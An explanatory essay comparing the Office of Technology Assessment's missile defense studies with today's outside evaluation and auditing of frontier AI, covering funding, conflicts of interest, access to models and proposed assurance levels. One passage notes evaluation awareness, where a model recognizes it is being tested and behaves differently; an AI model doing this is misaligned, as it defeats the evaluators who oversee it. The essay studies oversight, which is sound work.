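# The Office of Technology Assessment's missile defense and arms control studies as precedents for independent AI risk assessment

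## The Office of Technology Assessment and today's evaluators of frontier AI

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 as its own research agency to study the consequences of new technologies, and stopped funding it in 1995. Most of OTA's reports dealt with civilian matters such as energy, health care and telecommunications, but between 1979 and 1988 it also published studies on nuclear war, missile defense and arms control. Several of these studies concerned weapons that were secret or not yet built, and whose sponsors hoped for favorable findings.

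Outside assessors of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now work in circumstances similar in some respects to OTA's. An outside assessor is a person or organization that judges a system but is not part of its developer. The developer is whoever builds or promotes the system, which was a Pentagon office in OTA's day and is usually a company in the case of AI.

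### How OTA worked

During the 1960s members of Congress complained that almost all their technical advice came from the executive branch, which was also asking them for money. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), quotes a 1963 speech in which Senator Edward Bartlett said committees too often relied on "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the funds once Congress approved them. Congress eventually responded with the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, which gave it its own office to provide early warning of a technology's likely good and bad effects.

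A board of twelve legislators governed OTA, three from each party in each chamber. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The board appointed OTA's director for a term of up to six years, and the director sat on the board without a vote. OTA could begin a study only at the request of a committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board. In practice, most requests came jointly from a committee's chair and its senior minority member.

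The act required executive agencies to supply data and technical help when OTA asked, and it let OTA's board issue subpoenas by majority vote. But it barred OTA from operating laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities. OTA's staff worked instead from documents, interviews, calculations and expert judgment.

Princeton University's *The Assessment Process* describes how OTA conducted a typical study. Staff first checked whether OTA had the resources and whether interest in the topic was broad and bipartisan. The director then took a proposal to the board, which decided whether to proceed. For each major study, OTA assembled an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, which met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticize drafts. OTA sought a range of opinions on these panels and did not try to make the members agree. The staff wrote the report, outside experts reviewed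 it, and the board authorized its release. Copies went first to the committee that had requested the study, then to the public.

The panel for OTA's 1988 study of missile defense represented a spread of opinion, with executives from Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas, physicists from the weapons laboratories, and university computer scientists. One panelist, O'Dean Judd of Los Alamos, had become chief scientist of the missile defense program by the time the report came out. OTA thanked the panelists for their criticism and stated that it alone was responsible for the report's contents.

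A full assessment usually took one to two years, though some took longer. *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), a staff review of the agency's work, put the average at 24 months and reported that, according to congressional staff, reports sometimes arrived too late to be useful.

OTA was known for setting out options and leaving the choice to Congress. Many of its employees believed that the 1972 act forbade recommendations, but the staff group found no such rule in the act and no written policy from the board or a director. The group also read 18 OTA reports and judged that seven contained explicit or implicit recommendations. Offering options was therefore a habit, which OTA adopted out of prudence and followed inconsistently. Most congressional staff the group interviewed thought OTA was taking a risk when it told Congress what to do, although many accepted that the evidence would occasionally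 favor one option so strongly that OTA should say so.

### The security studies

OTA came to nuclear questions by way of a request to check someone else's figures. In the mid-1970s Defense Secretary James Schlesinger gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee surprisingly low estimates of the deaths that a limited nuclear war would cause. The committee asked OTA to examine them. OTA concluded that the Defense Department had made unreasonable assumptions, as *Physics Today* recalled in *An assessment of the effects of nuclear war*. Seven publications followed that bear on the comparison with AI:

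- *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979). The same committee asked what a nuclear war would do to civilians in the United States and the Soviet Union. OTA worked through four cases, from an attack on a single city to one using a large part of an arsenal, and concluded that the effects nobody can calculate are at least as important as the ones analysts try to quantify.
- *MX Missile Basing* (1981). The MX was a new American long-range missile, and the problem was where to put it so that it would survive a Soviet attack. OTA found five ways that looked feasible, none of them free of serious risks, high cost, important uncertainties or significant drawbacks.
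- Ashton Carter's *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984). Carter wrote this background paper under contract to OTA. It covers lasers, particle beams and other proposed means of destroying missiles from orbit.
- *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985). This was the full assessment for which Carter's paper prepared the ground. OTA asked whether the United States would want missile defenses if it could have them, as well as whether it could have them.
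- *Anti-Satellite Weapons, Countermeasures, and Arms Control* (1985). OTA prepared this companion report on threats to American military satellites.
- *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988). Congress ordered this study by law, in a classified and an unclassified version. OTA found major uncertainties about the cost, effectiveness and survivability of the proposed defenses, and expected great difficulty in producing software that anyone could depend on.
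- *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). Verification in arms control means checking from evidence that a party keeps to an agreed limit. Three congressional committees wanted to know how small an underground nuclear test could be and still be caught by earthquake-recording instruments. OTA answered that the United States could monitor tests above 10 kilotons with high confidence, and that the task grew harder below that.

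### Missile flight, the ABM Treaty and SDI

Much of OTA's reasoning about missile defense starts from how a long-range missile flies. Carter illustrated the flight with a hypothetical Soviet missile that performed like the American MX.

In the boost phase, three rocket stages burn one after another for just under three minutes and carry the missile to an altitude of about 200 kilometers. The missile is easiest to find and damage during this phase because its exhaust is extremely hot and its body is fragile compared with a warhead. All of its warheads (ten, in Carter's example) are still on board, and they fall far short if a defender disrupts the boost at any moment before the engines burn out. But the defender has only those few minutes, at the start of an attack, to see and strike the missile from space over enemy territory.

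After burnout, a small vehicle called the bus coasts upward with the warheads. For roughly 500 seconds it makes small changes to its course, releasing a warhead after each one, and it can also release decoys. The warheads and decoys then fall freely through space. This long midcourse phase gives a defender more time but many more targets. In a vacuum, a light decoy travels exactly as a heavy warhead does, so sensors have trouble telling them apart.

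Reentry begins at about 100 kilometers, a little over two minutes before impact. Air resistance slows the lighter objects and exposes many of the decoys. But by then the warheads are close to their targets, and a defender on the ground can protect only the area nearby.

The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 to keep their defenses against ballistic missiles very small. Each country could research any kind of defense in the laboratory. Outside the laboratory, it could develop and test only fixed, land-based systems and deploy only one specified system of that type. Supporters of the treaty thought both countries were safer when neither could hope to shield itself from retaliation.

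President Ronald Reagan reopened the question of missile defense in a televised speech on March 23, 1983, when he called on American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." The research program that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press nicknamed "Star Wars." In 1984 the Defense Department set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to run it. The ABM Treaty would have barred the United States from developing, testing or deploying most of the advanced systems under discussion.

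Many people took Reagan to be promising a perfect shield. According to OTA's 1988 report, SDIO never adopted that goal. Its plan by 1987 was to deploy defenses in three phases:

| Phase | Main elements | SDIO's aim | OTA's optimistic dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Hundreds of satellites, each carrying about ten small rockets; thousands of ground-launched interceptors | Make Soviet planners less sure what an attack would achieve | 1995–2000 |
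| Two | More interceptors in orbit; particle beams to tell warheads from decoys | Prevent the Soviets from destroying many strategic targets | 2000–2010 |
| Three | Ground-based lasers that strike missiles by way of mirrors in orbit | Eliminate the threat from nuclear ballistic missiles | 2005–2015 |

OTA called its own dates very optimistic but arguably plausible. Only the first phase was a definite proposal. In 1984, Carter had described the whole subject as paper concepts, too vague for the detailed analysis that engineers had been able to give earlier missile defenses. OTA was judging a system that existed mainly as plans, research results and laboratory devices.

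### Who evaluates frontier AI

In late 2026, prominent outside assessors of frontier AI include two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which have both tested models before release. Nonprofit groups also work in this area. METR is best known for measuring how much AI systems can do on their own, and Apollo Research for testing models for deception. Others include Transluce, SaferAI, and AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies.

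Much of their work consists of evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an evaluation broadly as any activity that measures, characterizes or analyzes the properties of an AI system or of the organization that runs it. A common kind is a test of a model. To find out whether a model could help with cyberattacks, for example, an evaluator might set up a closed network of computers with known weaknesses, give the model tools and a goal, run it many times and count how often it breaks in. The evaluator must then judge what the resulting score means outside the test, where targets differ, defenders respond and criminals may know better ways of prompting the model. This judgment is the part of an evaluator's work that most resembles OTA's.

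The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would go further. Auditors would have deep access to information that a company does not publish, and would use it to check the company's claims about safety and security and to examine its practices as well as its models. Few outside assessments come close to this today. Most rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer grants more access, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can strongly influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor may publish.

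Outside testing has still had practical results. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government testers found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Developers also cite outside findings in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's behavior and risks.

### What the two have in common

The comparison between OTA's weapons studies and AI evaluation is an inference from two separate sets of documents, not a summary of an existing debate. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies can safely show secrets to outsiders, and their examples include financial auditors, product-testing laboratories and penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own computer systems. The Congressional Research Service mentions AI in its report on whether to revive OTA, as one of several emerging technologies likely to have large effects on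 society, but the report is about how Congress should get technical advice, not how to test AI models.

The comparison rests on three conditions. The first is that the people who depend on the developer's claims cannot check them directly. Members of Congress could not inspect a secret weapons program, and much of the research for the MX study required classified sources. Customers, legislators and the public are in a similar position with a frontier model. They can use the released product, but they cannot see how the company trained it, which more capable systems the company runs internally, or whether anyone softened an unwelcome test result. An outside assessor is useful to them only if the assessor has more access than they do or can reason better from public information.

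A missile defense also could not have been tested realistically before a war, because nobody could rehearse a full Soviet nuclear attack. OTA gave this as the main reason to doubt that dependable software could be built. SDIO officials disagreed, saying that adequate testing would be possible and that the armed forces had already deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defense without testing either as a complete system.

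AI evaluators can run the actual model thousands of times, whereas OTA had no working SDI system to run. But evaluators cannot easily reproduce the setting in which serious harm would occur, such as months of use by millions of people, some of them hostile. They also face a problem that OTA did not, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Evaluators can therefore test AI models more realistically than OTA could test SDI, but their tests still fall short on the gravest risks.

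Finally, the developer has a large stake in the result. SDIO was asking for budgets well above what Congress had given it in the program's first four years. An AI company that delays or withholds a model may lose customers and fall behind its rivals, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on companies' own safety teams to narrow their work or approve a release early. Not every OTA study fits this pattern. *The Effects of Nuclear War* had no developer in the ordinary sense, and in the seismic study the party with a possible motive to mislead was the Soviet government. The missile defense studies are the closest match, because the office promoting the system also held much of the information about it.

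## Who orders and pays for an assessment, and what the developer stands to gain

Only Congress and OTA itself could start an OTA study, and Congress supplied the money. SDIO could not commission a study, choose its subject or pay for it. The *Technology Assessment Act of 1972* authorized up to $5 million for OTA's first two fiscal years and "such sums as may be necessary" after that. It also barred OTA's director and deputy director from holding any other job, and they needed the board's approval before taking a role in any organization that had a contract with OTA.

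OTA was not fully separate from the executive branch. Agencies could lend it employees, with or without payment, and it could accept unpaid help and gifts of property. But its budget came from Congress, so the officials running a weapons program could not punish it for an unwelcome report by cutting its funds, although the program's supporters in Congress could try. According to the Congressional Research Service, OTA's yearly appropriation rose from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to a peak of $21.3 million in 1995, and from 1985 onward Congress limited its staff to 143 employees.

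### The order for the 1988 study

Congress ordered both versions of OTA's 1988 report on SDI, classified and unclassified, in Public Law 99-190, which provided continuing appropriations for fiscal year 1986. OTA was to determine whether SDI was technically feasible, what its implications were, and whether the defenses could survive and function after a preemptive attack by an opponent "possessing comparable technology." In the conference report explaining the bill, House and Senate negotiators also asked OTA to analyze whether SDI's software requirements could be met.

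This wording led OTA to examine what would happen if the United States and the Soviet Union had comparable defenses in space, where each might gain by striking the other's satellites first. Neither SDIO, the developer, nor its contractors had seriously studied this case, and OTA found that SDIO's own analyses assumed American missile defense technology would remain superior to Soviet technology. A developer that wrote its own terms of reference could have left the question out.

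The order also limited what OTA could assess. Many technical experts agreed that significant parts of SDI research served the national interest, but they disagreed about whether that research belonged in a program aimed at an early decision to deploy. OTA noted the disagreement but did not try to resolve it because the question was outside its mandate.

The advisory panel had 18 members, and H. Guyford Stever of the National Academy of Engineering chaired it. Three members came from the weapons laboratories at Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore, and others worked for military contractors. The panel also had prominent critics of SDI, including the physicist Richard Garwin and David Parnas, a computer scientist who had resigned from an SDIO advisory group in 1985 because he believed nobody could make the software trustworthy. SDIO's chief scientist was an invited observer, and O'Dean Judd, the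 panelist from Los Alamos, later took that post. The balance of such a panel was sensitive after the quarrel over Carter's 1984 paper.

OTA also drew on interested parties outside the panel. It thanked more than 30 organizations, including SDIO, for making their staff available. Most were contractors, laboratories and military offices. SDIO's assistant director for countermeasures joined analysts from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the State Department at a January 1987 workshop on how the Soviet Union might respond to SDI.

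OTA could hardly have avoided these people, since they had much of the technical knowledge. As safeguards, it also heard from critics, printed the advisers' names and employers at the front of the report, and left the conclusions to its own staff. A footnote disclosed Judd's new job. These measures let readers see who had an interest in the outcome, but not how much any adviser had influenced the text.

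### What SDIO had at stake

SDI was growing quickly when Congress ordered the study. The Congressional Budget Office's *Analysis of the Costs of the Administration's Strategic Defense Initiative 1985-1989* (1984) described plans to raise spending from $991 million in 1984 to almost $3.8 billion in 1986. SDI's share of the Pentagon's research budget would rise from about 4 percent in 1984 to about 16 percent in 1989, based on press figures for later years. Much of the early program was older research under a new name. All but $50 million of the 1984 money came from programs that predated Reagan's speech, but by 1986 new money would make up 52 percent of the total.

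In March 1987, while OTA was at work on its study, the Congressional Budget Office (1987) told a House hearing that the administration wanted $5.2 billion for the Pentagon's SDI research in the next fiscal year and about $37 billion over five years. Congress regularly approved less than the administration requested. The Missile Defense Agency, a successor to SDIO, lists the amounts in *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*:

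| Fiscal year | Requested (billions) | Appropriated (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.8 | $1.4 |
| 1986 | $3.7 | $2.8 |
| 1987 | $4.8 | $3.2 |
| 1988 | $5.2 | $3.6 |
| 1989 | $4.5 | $3.7 |

The appropriation for 1989 alone was more than 170 times OTA's largest annual budget.

Congress continued to appropriate less than SDIO requested. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programs for Congress and is now called the Government Accountability Office, reviewed the spending after ten years. It put the total cost through fiscal year 1993 at $30.4 billion, including research by the Department of Energy. Appropriations for SDIO had averaged 29 percent below its requests. GAO criticized the executive branch for basing projects on "unrealistic and overly optimistic funding requests and schedules" and then having to cut them back. SDIO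 canceled Starlab, an experiment in tracking targets and pointing weapons, after spending $600 million on it.

SDIO therefore had to win over Congress every year, and OTA's report bore directly on Congress's decision. OTA listed a return to the kind of missile defense research done before SDI as one of Congress's options. Contractors and laboratories also stood to lose money if Congress chose it. These stakes gave people in the program a reason to emphasize good news, though they don't prove that anyone misled Congress. GAO examined two disputes in which critics said people in the program had done something worse than emphasize good news.

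### The X-ray laser letters

The X-ray laser was one of the most ambitious weapons under study. It would use a nuclear explosion to send beams of X-rays toward distant missiles in the instant before the device destroyed itself. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California worked on it and used underground nuclear tests to check their calculations. The University of California ran the laboratory for the Department of Energy.

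Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped found Livermore, promoted the laser in letters to senior officials. In December 1983 he told George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he wrote to the arms control negotiator Paul Nitze that one device "the size of an executive desk" might be able to destroy all of the Soviet Union's land-based missiles. He was describing Super-Excalibur, a more powerful version of the laser that was still mainly theoretical and that Livermore had not tried in a nuclear test.

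Roy Woodruff, the Livermore official responsible for the program, thought these statements were too optimistic and drafted letters of correction to Keyworth and Nitze. The first would have changed "quantitative" agreement to "qualitative," which implied a weaker understanding of the physics. The second called the kind of weapon Teller had described "not impossible, but very unlikely." Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, said he preferred that Woodruff not send the letters, and Woodruff did not. Batzel later explained that Keyworth was a physicist who knew Teller to be a "technical optimist." Batzel objected to the second letter because it discussed funding outside the usual budget process. Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985 and later filed a grievance with the university.

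Representative George Brown asked GAO to investigate. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) compared what Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood had told officials with what Livermore had said through its official channel, which included Woodruff. It found that the official channel had made statements similar to most of those Woodruff disputed. In January 1984, for example, Woodruff himself had written that two of Teller's three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. He had also been able to give his views to Keyworth and Nitze in person, and had met with Nitze for about two hours.

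GAO did not determine whether Teller or Woodruff was right. It compared Teller's statements with Livermore's official ones without checking whether the official ones were accurate. The Livermore scientists it interviewed disagreed about whether the disputed claims were accurate. The similarity between Teller's statements and the official ones is weak evidence that his claims were sound, because people in the same laboratory, hoping for the same funding, could have shared his optimism. Livermore's official forecasts for an earlier version of the laser assumed budgets that the laboratory never received.

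Other evidence supports some of Woodruff's caution. Batzel told a House committee in 1986 that no data supported the claim about the desk-sized weapon, although he later told GAO that none refuted it either. Wood had briefed the CIA's director in April 1985 using test results that Livermore later found were incorrect. In an earlier review, GAO (1986) had described the X-ray laser as a research program with many unresolved issues and reported that Livermore's own scientists had questioned some of the data.

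The Department of Energy had already chosen its own two investigators, a former director of Livermore and a former president of Sandia, another of the department's weapons laboratories. They concluded that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had offered their views as individuals, and the officials who received those views said they had not felt misled. Some members of Congress were dissatisfied with GAO's report as well. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989), Representative Fortney Stark led an effort to make GAO retract it, and GAO refused.

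### The Homing Overlay test

The second dispute was over a successful experiment. Earlier American missile defenses used nuclear warheads because their interceptors could not get close enough to destroy a target without them. In the Homing Overlay Experiment, the Army tried to destroy a mock warhead by hitting it with an interceptor. The first three attempts failed. On June 10, 1984, an interceptor hit its target above the Pacific at a combined speed of more than four miles per second, according to *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an article in The Eagle by an Army command's historical office.

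In August 1993 the *New York Times* reported that officials had rigged this test as part of a program to deceive the Soviet Union, and that the false information had also reached Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says* repeated a remark the *New York Times* had attributed to an unnamed scientist: "The hit looked beautiful, so Congress didn't ask questions."

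GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) rejected the central accusation but confirmed that the Defense Department had a deception plan to make near misses look like hits and so influence Soviet views of American missile defense. The plan was in place for the first two tests, did not affect their outcomes, and ended before the third. GAO concluded from the records that the interceptor in the fourth test was guided by its own infrared sensor and did hit and destroy the target. The target carried a radar beacon, but according to the Army, the interceptor had no receiver for the signal.

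GAO also found that the department had made the target easier to see in infrared to help the sensor detect it. The auditors considered this reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would perform. They concluded that the Army and the Defense Department had not misrepresented the interceptor's performance. But the department had not told Congress about the deception plan or the change to the target.

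The test showed that an interceptor could steer itself into an object at enormous speed. Because the target had been made easier to detect, the test was weaker evidence that the sensor could find an unenhanced one. Members of Congress who knew only about the hit could not have drawn that distinction. The Army's 2007 article uses GAO's findings about the beacon to defend the test but leaves out the deception plan and the enhanced target.

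### Selective reporting in AI

AI developers can also mislead with accurate results by publishing only the best ones. Chatbot Arena is a website that shows users answers from two unnamed models and asks which they prefer. It turns the votes into a public ranking, which companies have used to advertise new models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported that the site had let a few companies privately test several unreleased versions of a model and then choose which score to publish. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

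Selecting the best score inflates the result even when every version is equally good. Each measured score combines a model's true rating with random error from the users, questions and opponents it happened to get. The highest of several scores probably had a favorable error. If 27 identical models had independent, normally distributed errors, the top score would be on average about two standard deviations too high. Real versions differ, so part of an improvement may be genuine, but a reader who does not know how many versions the company tried cannot tell how much.

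The Llama 4 model that first ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena was an experimental version tuned for conversation, different from the one Meta released to the public. The site's operators said Meta should have made this clearer and announced that they would change their rules. When they added the released version, it ranked far lower. A few weeks later, Singh and colleagues published their paper. The operators disputed parts of it and declined to publish scores for unreleased models, saying the public could not try them. They were more receptive to a proposal to change how often the site selects each model for comparison.

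### Who pays AI evaluators

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so their funding most resembles OTA's. Nonprofit evaluators rely on different mixes of donations, grants and contracts. METR has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. This help is valuable, and a company that dislikes an evaluator's findings could stop providing it.

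In most industries, companies pay their own private auditors, so an auditor that hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. If the company can choose among several auditors, it may prefer one known for leniency, which puts pressure on the others to become more lenient. An auditor can favor its client without falsifying anything, by agreeing to a narrow scope, accepting the company's choice of tests, or describing a serious weakness in mild language.

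Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, partly because they doubt that governments alone have enough expertise and flexibility. To protect the auditors' independence, they propose:

- Mandatory disclosure of financial relationships between auditors and AI companies.
- Standard terms of engagement, to prevent companies from shopping for a favorable auditor.
- Cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing, in either direction.
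- Urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

A strict cooling-off rule could have prevented Judd from moving so quickly from OTA's panel to SDIO. In AI, such a rule would also make qualified assessors harder to find, because few people understand frontier models well and many of those who do have worked for a leading company.

The proposal for new payment arrangements is the least developed of the four, though it addresses the main source of the conflict. Companies could, for instance, pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose the auditors and pay them from it. OTA's funding was simpler. Congress needed the information and paid for it, which it could do because it was a single customer with a budget. Millions of users, along with insurers, investors and other businesses, rely on an AI company's safety claims, and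 none of them has an obvious reason to pay for an audit that benefits everyone.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Separately, companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would fund public assessments of audit quality.

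Auditors would be free to define their own measures instead of only confirming the results of tests the company had selected. The company could correct factual errors but should not unduly influence the conclusions. Each report would use a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence readers could place in it.

Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, AVERI and other organizations that evaluate AI or promote audits. Their experience makes them well qualified to describe the problem, but they have a stake in recommending wider auditing, which could bring their organizations more work and influence.

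### Laws on disclosure and outside scrutiny

Until recently, an AI company could usually decide whether to let outsiders examine its unpublished information. New laws are beginning to change this, although most of the American ones focus on disclosure. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the state requirements. The Next Web reported on the European Commission's new powers in August 2026.

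| Law | Takes effect | Main duties or powers | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days; whistleblowers receive protection | No required yearly audit |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | No required yearly audit |
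| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Disclosure duties similar to those in California and New York | Yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Commission's powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 | The Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider | The Commission can evaluate models |

A safety framework is a document in which a company explains how it will identify and manage severe risks. Requiring companies to publish one gives outsiders commitments to hold them to, but not the internal records needed to check whether a company has kept them. Incident reports add useful information, but the company usually has to notice the incident first and recognize that it must report it.

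Illinois goes further. Its law, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, so these companies will not be able to avoid an audit by declining to hire an auditor. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, a compulsory audit can still have the conflict of interest that Brundage and colleagues describe.

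Like OTA, the European Commission is a public body that can examine a developer's product without the developer ordering or paying for the assessment. It also has enforcement powers that OTA never had, including fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OTA could only report to Congress, which then decided whether to change SDI's budget.

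## Access to secret and proprietary systems

OTA had a legal right to information from executive agencies, but its analysts needed security clearances to see the most sensitive files. Ashton Carter, a former OTA employee working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote OTA's 1984 paper on space weapons, and Peter Sharfman ran the OTA program that published it. Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, reported that both men had "Q-Sigma" clearances, which let them attend briefings on the designs of specific nuclear weapons. No congressman's personal aide had a clearance that high, and only a handful of committee staff did.

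Warner wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, and believed that OTA had mishandled secrets. He had a reason to emphasize how much OTA's people had seen, but Carter described his own access similarly.

According to Warner, Carter spent three days at Lawrence Livermore in October 1983 and was briefed there on the X-ray laser. Carter also thanked officials at the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories, the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, the Army's missile defense command and the CIA. He drew on studies done for the executive branch, including work for the Defense Department on how quickly a missile's engines could finish burning. One study he cited on that subject, by the contractor Martin Marietta, was unclassified.

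Carter's clearance let him hear the laboratory's account of its own work at a briefing, but the quarrel over Edward Teller's letters shows why he could not simply accept that account. To judge it, he had his own knowledge of physics and help from about 30 experts named in his paper, including the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin.

### Carter's case for an unclassified account

Carter told readers that his paper was based on "full access to classified information," but he thought he could give "a fully adequate picture" of the subject without including any secrets.

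The first was that the important features of the proposed weapons followed from well-known physics, and experts had been discussing many of the ideas for 20 years. The second was that the ideas still existed only on paper, so there was little basis for a discussion detailed enough for classified numbers to matter. He thought it understandable that governments classify the properties of weapons already in development, as the MX missile was.

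Carter's access to the classified files mattered even though he left the secrets out. He could vouch that the files contained nothing to overturn the public argument, which a reader without a clearance could not have known.

Warner quotes a Livermore scientist who wrote to Senator Ted Stevens that Carter's paper contained concepts or analyses never published in the open literature. If so, Carter relied on classified work more than he acknowledged. The quoted passages do not identify the concepts or analyses, so an outsider cannot check the claim.

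Carter's first reason does not apply well to AI. A physicist can calculate the best possible performance of a laser without seeing it. Researchers have published the basic methods for training an AI model, but no established theory lets anyone calculate from those methods what a particular model will be able to do or how it will behave, so an evaluator usually has to test the model.

Public access can be enough to prove that a danger exists. An evaluator who gets a released chatbot to produce a working cyberattack has shown a problem without seeing anything secret. But a failed attempt is much weaker evidence of safety, because a more skilled user might succeed or the company might be running a more capable version internally.

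The second reason fails for any model already in use. Such a model is closer to the MX than to a laser in orbit, because it exists and its details affect the risk. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company can change how dangerous a system is by connecting it to a new tool, loosening a filter or altering the standing instructions sent with every request. Carter's reasoning works better for plans. If a company has only outlined how it would control a future model, an outsider who reads the outline may be able to criticize it about as well as an insider.

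This difference helps explain why three days at Livermore could be useful to Carter, while AI evaluators often find a few days inadequate. Much of his analysis relied on general principles, but an AI evaluator has to find most of the evidence in the particular model and in the records of the company that built it.

### What AI evaluators may see

Brundage and colleagues describe several kinds of access, from the public interface that most evaluators use to the inner workings of a model:

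- Public interface: The evaluator sends requests to the product and studies the answers. This shows how the product behaves at the time, with its safeguards in place.
- Model without safeguards: Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some questions and answers. An evaluator who can switch off the filters, or use a version trained to comply with everything, can measure the worst case if the safeguards fail.
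- Raw reasoning: Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The full text can help an evaluator understand why a model did something and whether it recognized a test.
- Internal documents: These include risk assessments, incident reports, meeting notes and records of how the company used its computers. An evaluator can compare them with the company's public commitments.
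- Staff interviews: Employees can explain how the company makes decisions in practice and help an evaluator interpret poorly documented data. The value of an interview depends on how candid they are.
- Weights and training data: Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. With access to them, an evaluator can examine the model's inner workings or train it further to see whether hidden abilities emerge. The training data can show whether the model had already seen the answers to a test.

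Companies have good reason to guard model weights, since a thief with a copy could run the model without its safeguards. Access to model internals remains very limited. Government institutes and a few private evaluators have some experience with models' raw reasoning and companies' internal documents. When METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it read both the redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. Both organizations revised their documents several times as a result.

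Companies planning a merger use a method that could also work for AI. They let a "clean team" study a rival's confidential records on condition that its members stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI company could have auditors work on its premises or on computers it monitors. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's material, though only on small models not in commercial use.

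A company may still refuse access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors judge a company less favorably if it refuses without justification, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | Length and access | What an auditor might conclude | What the auditor could miss |
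|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; several versions of a model through an interface, its raw reasoning, some internal information | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between written policy and practice; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; some access to model internals, samples of logs, safety documents, interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
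| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampering in the hardware supply chain |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

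AAL-1 and AAL-2 are suited to finding mistakes and carelessness. An AAL-1 auditor mostly accepts what the company says about itself, while an AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. Only the higher levels are meant to catch a company that is lying. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to verify an AI safety agreement.

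"Frontier AI Auditing" roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The paper, published in January 2026, describes AAL-1 as already achievable and counts METR's review of Anthropic among the first examples. It suggests that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon.

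One obstacle is that an auditor at the upper levels must be confident that the company has shown everything important, and very small actions can have large consequences. An employee could disable a safety feature in moments or carry a model's weights out of a data center on a USB stick. Rewards for whistleblowers might expose some omissions. Auditors could also compare the company's total computing capacity with its records of what each job used. If the records reliably accounted for 95 percent of capacity, any secret training run would have to fit within the other 5 percent. Accurate accounting of this kind is still technically difficult.

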